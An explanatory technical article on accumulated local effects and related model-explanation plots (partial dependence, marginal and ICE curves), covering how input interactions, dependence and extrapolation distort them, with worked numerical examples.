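# Accumulated local effects and how interactions between inputs distort explanations of fitted models

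## What it means for a model's inputs to interact

Inputs to a statistical model interact when the effect of one on the prediction depends on the value of another. Accumulated local effects (ALE) is a method for drawing how a model's predictions change as one input changes. Apley and Zhu (2016) proposed it in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models* for models whose formulas are too complicated to read, such as neural networks and boosted trees. ALE averages many small changes in the prediction to produce a single curve, so it can hide the differences between cases that arise when inputs interact.

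A fitted model is a function f(x1, ..., xd) that takes the values of d inputs and returns a prediction. A learning algorithm produces f from training data, a set of past cases with recorded inputs and outcomes, by searching for a function whose predictions are close to those outcomes. In a hospital, the cases are patients, the inputs might be age, temperature and blood pressure, and the outcome whether the patient died. If the outcome is a quantity, f(x) usually estimates its average among cases with inputs x, and if the outcome is yes or no, f(x) usually estimates a probability.

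Scholbeck, Casalicchio and colleagues (2022) point out in *Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions* that in a linear regression without interaction terms, raising an input by one unit changes the prediction by that input's coefficient, whatever the other inputs are. Neural networks have no such coefficients. Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022) note in *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* that a large weight inside a network may raise the prediction, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on everything else in the network. Analysts therefore study the fitted function by changing the inputs and observing the predictions.

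An analyst may need to say how a model uses an input, or to judge someone else's statement about it. In Apley and Zhu's medical example, a model appears to predict that the risk of a cardiac event falls as patients age. Either the model is unreliable or someone has discovered a surprising new phenomenon, and a doctor would want to know which. In their consumer credit example, a lender may have to show regulators that its risk model does not penalise applicants for their age or race. Suppose the lender produces a flat curve for age. A regulator who sees only that curve cannot tell whether the model does not use age or whether it raises the predicted risk of older applicants in one group and lowers it in another, so that the average hardly changes.

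### Explaining the model and explaining the world

In the mid-1990s, a large American project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. One of the systems learned that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of death. According to *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, it learned this rule because hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the care worked so well that a smaller share of them died than in the general population. The project's neural networks were its most accurate models, but the team decided against using them on patients. The team could have fixed the asthma problem, but it worried that nobody could see what else the networks had learned.

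The rule-based model does predict a lower risk for pneumonia patients who have asthma, but asthma doesn't protect them. A hospital that assumed it did would send home patients who badly need hospital care.

The kind of explanation someone wants depends on what they plan to do with it. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) contrasts a rejected loan applicant with a cancer biologist. The applicant wants to know what would change the bank's decision, so the explanation should describe the bank's own model, including its flaws. The biologist wants to know which genes determine how a leukaemia responds to drugs, and many different models could represent that equally well. If several genes are correlated and the model happens to use only one of them, explaining how the model works reveals little about the others.

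Freiesleben and colleagues describe the same split as one between an auditor and a scientist. The auditor distrusts the model and checks it against known facts or legal norms, while the scientist trusts it enough to learn from it. They argue that much research on interpretation conflates the two goals, and that a scientist should rely on a model only after several rounds of auditing and improvement.

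Zhu and Apley (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, take the auditor's side. They treat f as a given function, and if f is a poor model, they blame f rather than the method that explains it. In their example, a regression of scurvy on citrus consumption alone might lead a reader to conclude that citrus prevents the disease. Yet boiled citrus juice did not help sailors, because boiling degrades the vitamin C that prevents scurvy. An explanation that reports a strong effect of citrus describes that regression accurately, even though the regression lacks a relevant input.

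From here on, f means the fitted model, as it does in Apley and Zhu. *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation* (Heiß, Bögel and colleagues, 2026) instead uses f for the true relationship in the world and f̂ for the fitted model.

### Additive models and interactions

One model adds its two inputs, x1 and x2, and another multiplies them. The table gives their predictions when x1 is 0 or 1 and x2 is −1 or 1.

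| Model | Value of x2 | Prediction at x1 = 0 | Prediction at x1 = 1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f = x1 + x2 | −1 | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| f = x1 + x2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | +1 |
| f = x1·x2 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| f = x1·x2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | +1 |

In the sum, raising x1 from 0 to 1 adds 1 to the prediction whatever the value of x2. In the product, the same change has two possible effects with opposite signs, depending on x2, so we can't state the effect of x1 without specifying x2.

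A model is additive if it is a sum of functions of one input each: f(x) = c + f1(x1) + ... + fd(xd), where c is a constant. These functions can have any shape, so x1² + sin(x2) is additive although neither term is linear. *Function Trees* (Friedman, 2024) also defines additivity for a single input. A function is additive in xj if it is the sum of a part that depends only on xj and a part that does not involve xj. One can then study xj by itself, even if the other inputs interact with each other.

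Two inputs interact if the change in f that results from changing one of them depends on the value of the other. With two inputs, four predictions are enough to detect this. Take the change in f as x1 goes from 0 to 1 at x2 = 1, and subtract the same change at x2 = −1:

[f(1, 1) − f(0, 1)] − [f(1, −1) − f(0, −1)]

For the sum this gives 1 − 1 = 0, and for the product 1 − (−1) = 2. *How does this interaction affect me?* (2020) divides this four-corner difference by the step sizes and uses the result as a test. If it is not zero, no additive function can reproduce the predictions. A zero at one set of corners does not rule out an interaction elsewhere, so the general definition covers the whole range of inputs. *Predictive learning via rule ensembles* (Friedman and Popescu, 2008) gave this definition, and Friedman's later paper repeats it. Under it, two inputs interact if the square of the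 second derivative of f with respect to both, averaged over the data, is greater than zero. Without the squaring, a positive interaction in one region could offset a negative one in another.

Interactions need not be products. *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction* (2021) gives the example sin(x1 + x2), which cannot be written as a function of x1 plus a function of x2, even though it adds the two inputs. Interactions can also involve more than two inputs. One of Friedman's test functions contains the term 15(x4 + 0.4)(x5 − 0.6)(x6 + 0.2), in which x6 changes how strongly the effect of x4 depends on x5.

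Whether a model has interactions can also depend on the scale of its output. Caruana and colleagues built a later pneumonia model that adds up risk scores in log odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of death to the probability of survival. Adding one point raises the probability of death from 0.047 to 0.119 for a patient at −3, and from 0.50 to 0.73 for a patient at 0. A model that is additive in log odds therefore has interactions in probability, because the effect of each input depends on the patient's score from the other inputs. A claim that two inputs do or do not interact is incomplete unless the output scale is specified.

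The pneumonia model also contains interactions on its own scale. Besides one term for each of its 46 inputs, it includes terms for 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs, one of which is age and cancer. Risk rises with age for patients without cancer, but for patients with cancer it is highest among the youngest and declines for those who acquire the disease later in life. Caruana and colleagues attribute this to the difference between childhood and adult cancers. Adding the ten pairs raised a standard measure of how well the model ranks patients by risk (1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance) only from 0.8542 to 0.8576. An interaction can therefore reverse an input's effect for some patients while barely changing overall accuracy.

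### Local effects and main effects

The local effect of an input is the change in the prediction when that input changes slightly and the others stay fixed. For a smooth function, the local effect of x1 is the partial derivative ∂f/∂x1. This equals 1 everywhere in the sum above, but in the product it equals x2, so it differs from case to case.

Derivatives do not work for decision trees, whose predictions change in steps. Suppose a tree predicts a risk of 0.1 for patients under 65 and 0.3 for everyone else. The derivative with respect to age is zero at every age except 65, where it does not exist, so anyone who relied on it would conclude that age has no effect. A finite difference captures the effect, since the prediction at 70 minus the prediction at 60 is 0.2. Apley and Zhu therefore define local effects for the general case as differences in f across narrow intervals.

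Scholbeck and colleagues would replace derivatives with differences for all non-linear models. The slope of x² at x = 1 is 2, but increasing x from 1 to 2 adds 3, so a reader who takes the slope as the effect of a one-unit increase gets the wrong number. Differences also have drawbacks, as they acknowledge. The result depends on the size of the step and doesn't describe the shape of the function in between, and a long step can move a case into a region where the model had little training data.

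A local effect belongs to one case at one value of the input, and a data set of 10,000 patients has at least 10,000 local effects of age. Most people who ask how a model uses age want a single curve. A main effect is such a curve, a function of one input alone that summarises its effect after averaging over the other inputs. (Usage differs. Some authors keep the term for inputs that do not interact at all, and Zhu and Apley set it against a "total effect", which includes every interaction the input takes part in.)

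An additive model is a sum of functions fj(xj), one for each input. Apley and Zhu show that both ALE and partial dependence, an older method that averages predictions over the whole data set, recover each function up to a constant, so the averaging doesn't distort its shape.

When inputs interact, the average effect of one input depends on how the cases are weighted. In the product, raising x1 from 0 to 1 changes the prediction by −1 when x2 is −1 and by +1 when x2 is 1. If half the cases have each value, the average change is 0, although x1 changes the prediction in every case. If nine cases in ten have x2 = 1, the average change is 0.8 for the same function f. Friedman concludes that the effect of an interacting input is not well defined, and that an analyst can offer only a "nominal" effect, an average over some chosen distribution of the inputs, which mixes properties of the model with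 properties of the data.

### Dependence between inputs

Two inputs are statistically dependent if knowing one changes what to expect of the other. Height and weight are dependent, for example, because tall people tend to be heavy. People often confuse dependence with interaction, which is a property of the function f. Dependence is a property of the data, whether or not anyone fits a model to it.

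*Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution* (König, Günther and von Luxburg, 2024) uses invented exam results to distinguish interaction between inputs from dependence between them. A student earns 4 points for doing the homework and 4 for studying at least ten hours. Half the students do the homework and half study that long, but diligent students tend to do both, so 75% of students do either both or neither. The inputs don't interact, because homework adds 4 points whether or not a student studied. Yet students who did the homework average 7 points and those who didn't average 1, a gap of 6, because students who did the homework were also more likely to have studied.

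Dependence between inputs can hide an effect as well as inflate it. In another of their examples, homework adds 4 points and a review session adds 2, but students who did the homework tend to skip the session. Students who attended and those who didn't both average 3 points, so the session appears to have no effect.

Inputs can interact without being dependent. If two fair coins decide whether x1 is 0 or 1 and whether x2 is −1 or 1, the inputs are independent, but they still interact in f = x1·x2. Dependence and interaction can also occur together. König and colleagues keep the correlation between homework and studying but change the marking scheme so that either activity earns 8 points and doing both earns nothing more. Homework is then worth 8 points to a student who did not study and nothing to one who did.

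Dependence can still make interactions hard to identify. If x2 is nearly equal to x1 throughout the training data, then x1² and x1·x2 give nearly the same predictions there, and a learning algorithm has little basis for choosing between them. Friedman and Popescu warn that even a highly accurate model can therefore contain substantial "spurious" interactions, which are absent from the true relationship. An explanation of the world should leave these out, but an audit of the model should report them because they are part of f and will affect predictions for any new case in which x1 and x2 are not nearly equal.

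When inputs are dependent, a main effect can also vary with the cases it is averaged over. In the earlier product of x1 and x2, suppose that x2 is −1 or 1 equally often overall, but is 1 in three quarters of the cases with x1 = 1 and −1 in three quarters of the cases with x1 = 0. The average effect of raising x1 from 0 to 1 is then 0 over all cases, +0.5 over the cases with x1 = 1, and −0.5 over the cases with x1 = 0.

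## What partial dependence, marginal and individual curves average

Partial dependence plots, marginal plots and individual conditional expectation curves all start by taking a case, setting one of its inputs to a chosen value v, leaving the other inputs as recorded, and computing the model's prediction. Partial dependence and marginal plots average these predictions over different sets of cases to produce a single curve for the input, while individual conditional expectation curves don't average them.

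### The three curves

An individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve repeats this step for one case over a range of values:

ICE_i(v) = f(v, x2(i))

Here x1 is the input under study, and x2(i) stands for the values of all the other inputs in case i. For a 50-year-old patient, the curve for age shows the risk the model would predict at age 30, 40 or 80 if the patient's other inputs, such as temperature and blood pressure, stayed the same. In *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013) proposed plotting one such curve for every case in the data.

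Partial dependence (PD) is the average of these curves at each value of v:

PD(v) = (1/n) Σ f(v, x2(i)), summed over all n cases

Friedman introduced partial dependence (PD) in *Greedy Function Approximation* (2001) and suggested drawing a few of the individual curves to see how much they vary around the average. At every v, the average weights all cases equally, however far their own values of x1 are from v. The PD curve for age at 80 therefore includes a prediction for each 20-year-old in the data, with only the age changed to 80.

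The marginal plot, or M plot, uses only the cases that are already near v:

M(v) = (1/m) Σ f(v, x2(i)), summed over the m cases whose x1 is close to v

At 80, the marginal curve M averages over patients who are about 80. The names "marginal" and "partial dependence" (PD) are easy to mix up because some software, including the R package gbm, calls PD plots "marginal plots". With plenty of data, PD(v) approaches E[f(v, x2)], the average over the whole population, and M(v) approaches E[f(x1, x2) | x1 = v], the average over only those members with x1 = v.

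Take the product f = x1·x2 again, with the same dependence between the inputs as before, now written out as eight cases.

| | x2 = −1 | x2 = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| x1 = 0 | 3 cases | 1 case |
| x1 = 1 | 1 case | 3 cases |

All eight ICE curves start at 0 when x1 = 0, then four rise to 1 and four fall to −1. PD averages all eight, so it is 0 at both ends. At x1 = 1, the M plot averages only the four cases in the bottom row, three with a prediction of 1 and one with −1, which gives 0.5. The same function and data therefore give a flat PD curve, a rising M plot and ICE lines with slopes of +1 and −1, all computed correctly.

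### Cancellation

PD is flat in this example because x2 is 1 in half the cases and −1 in the other half, so the opposite effects cancel. The dependence between the inputs does not affect this cancellation.

PD recovers the terms of an additive model. Friedman showed in *Greedy Function Approximation* that it also completely describes how f varies with x1 if f is a product f1(x1)·f2(x2), because PD then equals f1(x1) multiplied by the average of f2(x2). This fails if that average is zero, as it is here, because PD is then a flat line at zero.

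Goldstein and colleagues produced the same effect with a model fitted to noisy data. They generated 1,000 cases with independent inputs, in which the slope of the outcome with respect to x2 was −5 if a third input was negative and +5 otherwise. They then fitted boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees. The PD curve made x2 appear to hardly matter, but the ICE curves formed two groups of nearly straight lines, one rising and one falling.

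Their medical example uses a clinical trial in which 156 patients with depression received either cognitive therapy or the drug paroxetine. The outcome was a symptom score after 15 weeks. The PD curve for treatment was flat, which suggests that the two treatments work equally well. For individual patients, however, switching from therapy to the drug changed the predicted score by anything from −3 to +3 points, almost a fifth of the range observed in the trial. The model generally predicted better results from therapy for married patients and from the drug for unmarried ones.

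A flexible model fitted to 156 people could produce such a pattern by chance, so Goldstein and colleagues simulated 19 data sets in which treatment had no interactions, refitted the model to each, and placed the real plot among the 19 others. The real plot was clearly identifiable. A viewer who guessed would pick it one time in twenty, so the result is fair evidence of an interaction, though it does not establish that marital status is the reason for it.

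ICE curves usually start at different heights, which makes differences in shape hard to see. Goldstein and colleagues therefore also centre the curves by subtracting from each its value at a common starting point, such as the lowest observed value of the input. If f is additive in that input, the centred curves coincide, so any spread between them comes from interactions with other inputs. A PD curve doesn't show this spread because it plots only the average of the ICE curves.

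ICE curves show that an input interacts with others, but not which ones. In the bicycle rental model in *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (Herbinger, Wright and colleagues, 2023), the hour of the day affects predicted rentals differently on working days and days off. Colouring the curves by type of day makes this visible, but an analyst has to think of trying that input, and with more complicated interactions the colours may form no clear pattern. Hundreds of overlapping curves are also hard to read. *Beyond Additive Decompositions* (2026) calls this the "spaghetti plot" problem and notes that summarising the curves requires choosing another way to aggregate them, such as quantiles or bands of variation.

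### Extrapolation

PD and ICE curves both require predictions for combinations of inputs that may never occur. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) describes a data set that records both sex and pregnancy. Any method that replaces pregnancy values without regard to sex will evaluate the model on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women.

Grömping (2020), in *Model-Agnostic Effects Plots for Interpreting Machine Learning Models*, separates two problems. Some combinations of input values are impossible, such as a six-year-old who is 193 cm tall. Others are meaningful but missing from the training data, and flexible models often predict badly for them. She considers these poor predictions more important than the impossible cases. An impossible case is easy to recognise, but a bad prediction for a plausible person is hard to tell from any other prediction.

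Extrapolated predictions can be right. In another simulation by Goldstein and colleagues, the outcome was 10x1², plus 1 if x2 was at least zero, and no training case had both inputs above zero. They fitted a random forest, which averages many decision trees, and its predictions in this empty region rose roughly in proportion to x1², as the true formula does. The training data included cases with positive x1 and negative x2, so the forest had some evidence about the effect of positive x1. A different algorithm could have made different predictions in the empty region.

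Goldstein and colleagues recommend marking each ICE curve at the value its case actually has, so that a reader can see which stretches have data nearby. They fitted a neural network to predict the quality of 5,000 Portuguese white wines, and its PD curve for pH rises steadily. The ICE curves for many wines low in alcohol instead fall at first and then rise at high pH. The rising stretch has no marks, so it is extrapolation, probably driven by the trend among wines higher in alcohol. The fall at low pH is supported by data, but it doesn't appear in the PD curve because that curve averages over all the wines.

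Different models can extrapolate very differently from the same data. Parr and Wilson (2020), in *Partial Dependence through Stratification*, fitted four kinds of model to 10,000 New York apartment listings and drew the PD of rent on the number of bathrooms, and the curves differed starkly. Apartments with five bathrooms and one bedroom are rare, so the data barely constrain a model's predictions for them, yet PD gives such combinations full weight. Parr and Wilson take the disagreement as a reason to doubt the method. That is fair if the aim is to learn about rents, but someone auditing one model should expect its curve to differ from the others. The comparison also does not show how much of the disagreement comes from rare combinations and how much from ordinary differences in fit.

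Extrapolation can occur even when the inputs are independent. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) points out that evenly spaced values of v can be unrealistic. If most incomes in a data set are below 100,000 and one is 5 million, nearly all the evenly spaced points fall where there are no people. Placing the points at quantiles, so that equal numbers of cases lie between them, avoids this, but unrealistic combinations of inputs can still occur.

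### Omitted-variable bias

The M plot largely avoids extrapolation, because cases near v have realistic values of the other inputs. Its weakness is that the cases change along the curve. Patients near 80 differ from patients near 30 in many ways besides age, and the M plot includes the effects of all those differences.

For f = x1 + x2², the M plot of x1 is

M(v) = v + E[x2² | x1 = v]

If the inputs are independent, the second term is a constant and the curve has the right shape. If x2 tends to grow with x1, the second term grows too (for positive values), and the curve is too steep. This is omitted-variable bias, in which a regression on x1 alone attributes to x1 the effect of a correlated input that the analyst left out. In the exam example, this bias made homework worth 4 points appear to be worth 6.

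The M plot can slope for an input that the model does not use. If f = x2² and x2 follows x1, the M plot of x1 rises even though changing x1 never changes a prediction. Similarly, the M plot for age could slope for a lender's model that uses income but not age.

Grömping worked out how large the distortion can be in a model with an interaction, f = 200 + x1 − 0.5x2 + 0.1·x1·x2. In her example, x1 and x2 are normally distributed with means of 10 and 50 and standard deviations of 2 and 5. The PD of x2 is 210 + 0.5x2 whatever the correlation between the inputs, so it rises by 5 as x2 goes from 45 to 55. Her formulas for the M plot give a change over the same range of +26.6 if the correlation is 0.9 and −16.6 if it is −0.9. The M plot changes even though f stays the same, because the correlation affects the average value of x1 at each value of x2.

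*Greedy Function Approximation* rejected this kind of averaging in 2001 for the same reason, and Grömping knew of no scientific recommendation for it.

### Two simulations by Apley and Zhu

Apley and Zhu tested PD and ALE in two simulations where they knew the true formula, and included the M plot in the first. Both simulations used 200 cases with two inputs, x1 and x2. For each case, they drew a point uniformly along a segment of the line x2 = x1 and added independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to each input. The inputs were therefore strongly dependent, but it was still possible to tell their effects apart. The true response was x1 + x2², so a good curve should be a straight line for x1 and a parabola for x2.

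In the first simulation the response had no noise. Apley and Zhu grew a large decision tree and pruned it to 100 leaves, about the best size according to cross-validation (fitting the model on part of the data and testing it on the rest). The PD curve for x1 was much too high at small values of x1, and the PD curve for x2 was much too low at small values of x2. Because x2 is close to x1, both M plots were roughly v + v², so they nearly coincided and neither had the right shape. The ALE curves, which average differences in predictions among nearby cases, were close to the true effects.

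The errors in PD come from how a tree divides up its inputs. Each split cuts the space at one value of one input, and each final region, or leaf, gets a constant prediction based on the training cases inside it. Suppose a series of splits on x2 isolates the cases near (0.9, 0.9), whose response is about 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71. There are no training cases to the left of this group, so a split on x1 there would separate no cases, and the leaf can extend to x1 = 0.2. The tree then predicts 1.71 at (0.2, 0.9), where the true value is 0.2 + 0.81 = 1.01. In the opposite corner, a leaf built from cases near (0.2, 0.2) can predict 0.24 at (0.9, 0.2), where the true value is 0.94.

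The PD of x1 at 0.2 combines x1 = 0.2 with every value of x2 in the data, including the high ones, so it includes the overestimates from the top left corner. The PD of x2 at 0.2 includes the underestimates from the bottom right. If the tree had split on x1 instead, the errors would have had the opposite signs. Near the line, a split on either input separates almost the same cases, so the data provide little basis for choosing between them.

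Apley and Zhu ran a second simulation to check whether this was peculiar to trees. They added noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the response and fitted a neural network with one hidden layer of ten nodes. They repeated this 50 times, drawing 200 new cases and refitting the network each time. The ALE curves were close to the true effects in every repetition, while the PD curves were often too inaccurate to be of much use.

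In cross-validation, these networks explained between 96.5% and 97.5% of the variation in the response, close to the theoretical 97.2% for a perfect model. Cross-validation could not detect the problem because the test cases came from the same narrow band as the training cases. A high accuracy score is therefore no evidence that a PD curve is reliable when inputs are strongly dependent.

Apley and Zhu compared each curve with the true formula. As a description of the fitted tree, however, the PD curve is correct, because the tree does give those predictions in the corners. An auditor who expects the model to receive such cases should want to see those predictions. But the curve is a poor guide to how the tree uses x1 for cases like those it was trained on. The simulations also provide no evidence about cancellation, because the true formula is additive.

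### When partial dependence is the right average

PD at v is the average prediction if someone set x1 to v in every case and changed nothing else. *Causal Dependence Plots* (2023) shows that PD plots display "natural direct effects" on the model's output, which are the effects of setting one input while the others keep the values they had before the intervention. *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning* (2024), citing work by Zhao and Hastie, gives a condition for reading PD as an effect on the outcome itself. The other inputs must satisfy the back-door criterion, which means roughly that they account for the common causes of x1 and the outcome and include no consequences of x1.

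Forcing an input to a chosen value is realistic only for some inputs. A prediction for a man as if he were pregnant is not useful. But every patient in the depression trial could have received the other treatment, so a doctor would want the prediction under that treatment.

The model must also predict well for the forced combinations. Heiß and colleagues showed that if PD is computed on data not used in training, its systematic error at x1 = v equals the model's own systematic error there, averaged over the other inputs without regard to the value of x1. A model that is right on average for every combination, including those outside the data, therefore gives a PD curve that is right on average too. Apley and Zhu accept that PD might have been reliable in their example if the analyst had fitted a formula of the correct form, b0 + b1·x1 + b2·x2², and estimated only the three coefficients. Grömping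 agrees that such models extrapolate much more safely, but warns that when inputs are strongly correlated, even a simple regression can fail to distinguish between formulas that differ widely where there are no data.

### Telling the three faults apart

The faults have different causes, so it helps to check whether the inputs interact, whether they are dependent, and whether a better model would solve the problem.

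| Fault | Curves affected | Needs an interaction? | Needs dependent inputs? | Would a model that is right everywhere cure it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | PD, M plot | Yes | No | No |
| Extrapolation | PD, ICE | No | Usually | Yes |
| Omitted-variable bias | M plot | No | Yes | No |

A regulator who has only a lender's flat PD curve for age should ask for the centred ICE curves, with each applicant's actual age marked on their curve. If every curve is flat, changing age alone does not change the prediction for any of these applicants. If some curves rise and others fall near their marks, real effects are cancelling out in the average. If the curves all slope the same way near the marks and bend back only far from them, extrapolated predictions have flattened the average. If the lender's M plot slopes while every ICE curve is flat, the slope comes from income or some other input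 that changes with age.

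## Computing an accumulated local effects curve

Accumulated local effects (ALE) largely avoids both the extrapolation of partial dependence (PD) and the omitted-variable bias of the M plot. It slightly changes the input being studied in each case and records how much that case's prediction changes.

### The definition

For a smooth function, Apley and Zhu define the curve for an input xj as

ALE(x) = ∫ E[∂f/∂xj | Xj = z] dz − constant

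where z runs from the lowest value of the input up to x. The expectation averages the local effect ∂f/∂xj over the members of the population whose value of the input is z, the same group that the M plot uses. The integral then adds up these average slopes along the range. Suppose the predicted risk of death rises with age by 0.001 a year on average between 30 and 50, and by 0.004 a year between 50 and 80. The curve then rises by 0.02 over the first stretch and by 0.12 over the second. The constant gives the curve a mean of zero over the population, so the starting point of the integral doesn't matter.

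Trees have no useful derivatives, so the general definition uses differences. It cuts the range into K intervals with edges z0, z1, ..., zK:

ALE(x) = lim Σ E[f(zk, X\j) − f(zk−1, X\j) | Xj in (zk−1, zk]] − constant

Here X\j is all the other inputs, the sum covers the intervals up to the one that contains x, and the limit is taken as the interval widths go to zero. Apley and Zhu prove that the two definitions agree if f has continuous derivatives. Under mild conditions, the limit also exists if f has finitely many jumps, and the curve then jumps by the average height of each one. For the tree that predicts a risk of 0.1 under 65 and 0.3 for everyone else, the ALE curve is flat up to 65, rises by 0.2 there, and is flat after that.

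### The estimator, worked by hand

Because the data set is finite, the estimator uses a fixed number of intervals, or bins, and averages over the cases in each.

1. Choose the bin edges. Apley and Zhu place them at quantiles of the input, so that every bin holds about the same number of cases.
2. For each case, compute two predictions, one with the input at the lower edge of the case's bin and one with it at the upper edge. Leave the other inputs as recorded, and subtract the first prediction from the second.
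3. Average these differences within each bin.
4. Add up the averages from left to right. The running total is the height of the curve at each upper edge, starting from 0 at the lowest edge.
5. Centre the curve by subtracting its average over all cases.

Take f = x1·x2, six cases, and bin edges at 0, 1, 2 and 3.

| Case (x1, x2) | Bin | Prediction at lower edge | Prediction at upper edge | Difference |
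|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0) | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.8, 1) | 0 to 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (1.3, 1) | 1 to 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| (1.6, 2) | 1 to 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| (2.2, 2) | 2 to 3 | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| (2.7, 3) | 2 to 3 | 6 | 9 | 3 |

The bin averages are 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, and the running totals are 0.5, 2.0 and 4.5. Each bin holds two cases, so the average of the totals over the cases is 2.33. Subtracting 2.33 from each total gives −1.83 at x1 = 1, −0.33 at x1 = 2 and 2.17 at x1 = 3. The curve starts at −2.33 at x1 = 0, and straight lines join the points. A case's value of x1 only determines its bin, so the estimate would be the same if the first case had x1 = 0.1.

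Software may place the same curve at a different height. The formula in Apley and Zhu's paper gives each case the curve's value at the upper edge of its bin. Apley's R package ALEPlot, in *R/ALEPlot.R*, instead uses the average of the curve's values at the two edges. In the example, it subtracts 1.58 rather than 2.33, so the whole curve sits 0.75 higher. Grömping notes that the level of an ALE plot has no meaning of its own, and that readers should look at the changes from one input value to another.

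The PD curve for the same six cases is the straight line PD(v) = 1.5v, because the average of x2 is 1.5. The ALE curve gets steeper, with slopes of 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, because cases with a larger x1 also have a larger x2. Both curves rise by 4.5 between 0 and 3, but only because these bins have equal widths and equal numbers of cases. PD requires predictions at points such as (3, 0) and (0, 3), which are far from every case, while ALE changes x1 by at most 0.8 for any case.

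The M plot averages the predictions at the recorded values, which gives bin means of 0.4, 2.25 and 6.25. The average of x1 rises from 0.65 in the first bin to 2.45 in the third. Over that range, the M plot rises by 5.85, the ALE curve by 2.8 and the PD curve by 2.7. The M plot rises about twice as much because it also reflects the increase in x2, whose average rises from 0.5 to 2.5.

### Why paired differences remove the effect of correlated inputs

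The advantage over the M plot is easiest to see in an additive model. Keep the same cases and bins, but let f = x1 + x2². The difference for a case in bin k is

(zk + x2²) − (zk−1 + x2²) = zk − zk−1

The term x2² appears in both predictions and cancels. Each bin average is therefore 1, and the ALE curve is a straight line with a slope of 1, as it should be. The M plot's bin means are 1.15, 3.95 and 8.95, so it rises by 7.8 while x1 rises by 1.8.

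Apley and Zhu compare the differences in ALE to paired differences elsewhere in statistics. A trial that measures the same patients before and after a treatment removes the fixed differences between patients, whereas comparing treated patients with untreated ones may not. Similarly, ALE compares two predictions for the same case, while the M plot compares predictions for different cases.

The cancellation removes every part of f that does not involve x1, however strongly the inputs are correlated. If a lender's model uses income but not age, the two predictions for each applicant are identical and the ALE curve for age is flat, even if the M plot slopes. Interactions with x1 remain. In the product, each difference equals x2 times the bin's width, so the slope of the curve still depends on which cases are in the bin.

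### Choosing the bins

The estimated curve is straight within each bin, so it cannot show detail narrower than a bin. But narrower bins hold fewer cases, which makes their averages noisier. Heiß and colleagues show that the variance of a bin's average is the variance of the differences in the bin divided by the number of cases. ALEPlot uses 40 bins by default. Apley and Zhu used 100 for 17,393 hourly bicycle rental counts, which left about 174 cases in each bin.

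In *ALE Intervals, Piece-Wise Constant Models and Categorical Features*, Fritz tested different numbers of bins on functions with known ALE curves. The first function was a cubic in x1 plus a cubic in x2, with 100 cases. Two bins produced an almost straight line, and ten followed the true curve well. Because the function is additive, a single case gives the exact change across its bin, so extra bins do no harm. Fritz then multiplied the two cubics, which made the differences in a bin depend on x2. With 25 bins of four cases each, the curve was worse above x1 = 7.5 than with ten bins of ten cases.

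Errors also carry forward, because the curve is a running total. If the average in one bin is too high by 2, the curve is too high by 2 at every later edge relative to the earlier ones, though its slope in the later bins may be correct. The curve's slope over a short stretch is therefore more reliable than the difference between its two ends.

A bin that is too wide can hide an effect completely. One of Fritz's functions equals 10 if x1 is between 4.9 and 5.1 and 0 everywhere else. With 20 or 30 bins, that whole interval fell inside one bin. The function was 0 at both edges of the bin, so the curve was flat. Similarly, a lender's model that penalised only applicants aged 40 would have a flat ALE curve if the nearest bin edges were 38 and 42. An auditor can guard against this by moving the edges or by drawing individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves on a fine grid.

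Adding bins does not always solve the problem. In another of Fritz's examples, f had steps whose direction and size depended on x2. With 50 bins for 100 cases, only two cases determined the estimated size of one step, which was −3. If x2 had been slightly higher in one of them, the estimate would have been −1. Drawing the curve with several numbers of bins is worthwhile, because any feature that appears with only one of them is suspect.

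Bins at quantiles are never empty, but they can be very wide where data are sparse. In the earlier example of incomes mostly below 100,000 with one of 5 million, the top bin might run from 90,000 to 5 million. ALE would then compute a prediction at 5 million for everyone in that bin. ALE limits extrapolation less when bins are wider. Bins of equal width avoid such large changes in the input, but some may be empty. An empty bin has no average, so the software has to fill in a value or leave a gap.

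According to its documentation, Seldon's *ALE*, the Alibi software library requires at least four cases per bin by default but lets the analyst set the bin edges by hand. It also marks the deciles of the input along the axis, so a reader can see where the curve rests on few cases. Four cases are very few when inputs interact, as Fritz's 25-bin curve showed.

### Discrete inputs and unordered categories

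If an input takes only a few values, many of its quantiles coincide. ALEPlot merges repeated edges, so the hour of the day, with 24 values, gives at most 23 bins even if the analyst asks for 100. Each bin includes its upper edge but not its lower one, so the step from hour 7 to hour 8 is an average over the cases recorded at hour 8. The first bin also includes the cases at the lowest value. A newer R package keeps a separate bin for the minimum and likewise limits the number of bins to the number of distinct values, according to its manual, R-universe's *Package 'ale'*.

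ALE no longer protects against extrapolation when an input is yes-or-no. The only possible step is from no to yes, and ALEPlot averages the resulting change in prediction over every case in the data, which gives exactly the difference between the two PD values. In the data set that records sex and pregnancy, the ALE estimate for pregnancy would include predictions for pregnant men, just as PD does.

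Categories such as city districts have no natural order, but ALE needs one because it adds up steps between neighbouring categories. Apley and Zhu place categories next to each other when their cases have similar values of the other inputs, so that moving a case to the next category creates a realistic combination. For every pair of categories and every other input, their method calculates a distance between 0 and 1. This distance is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions if the input is numerical, and half the sum of the absolute differences in proportions if it is categorical. For example, if 80% of the homes in one district have a balcony and 30% of those in another do, the distance for that input is 0.5.

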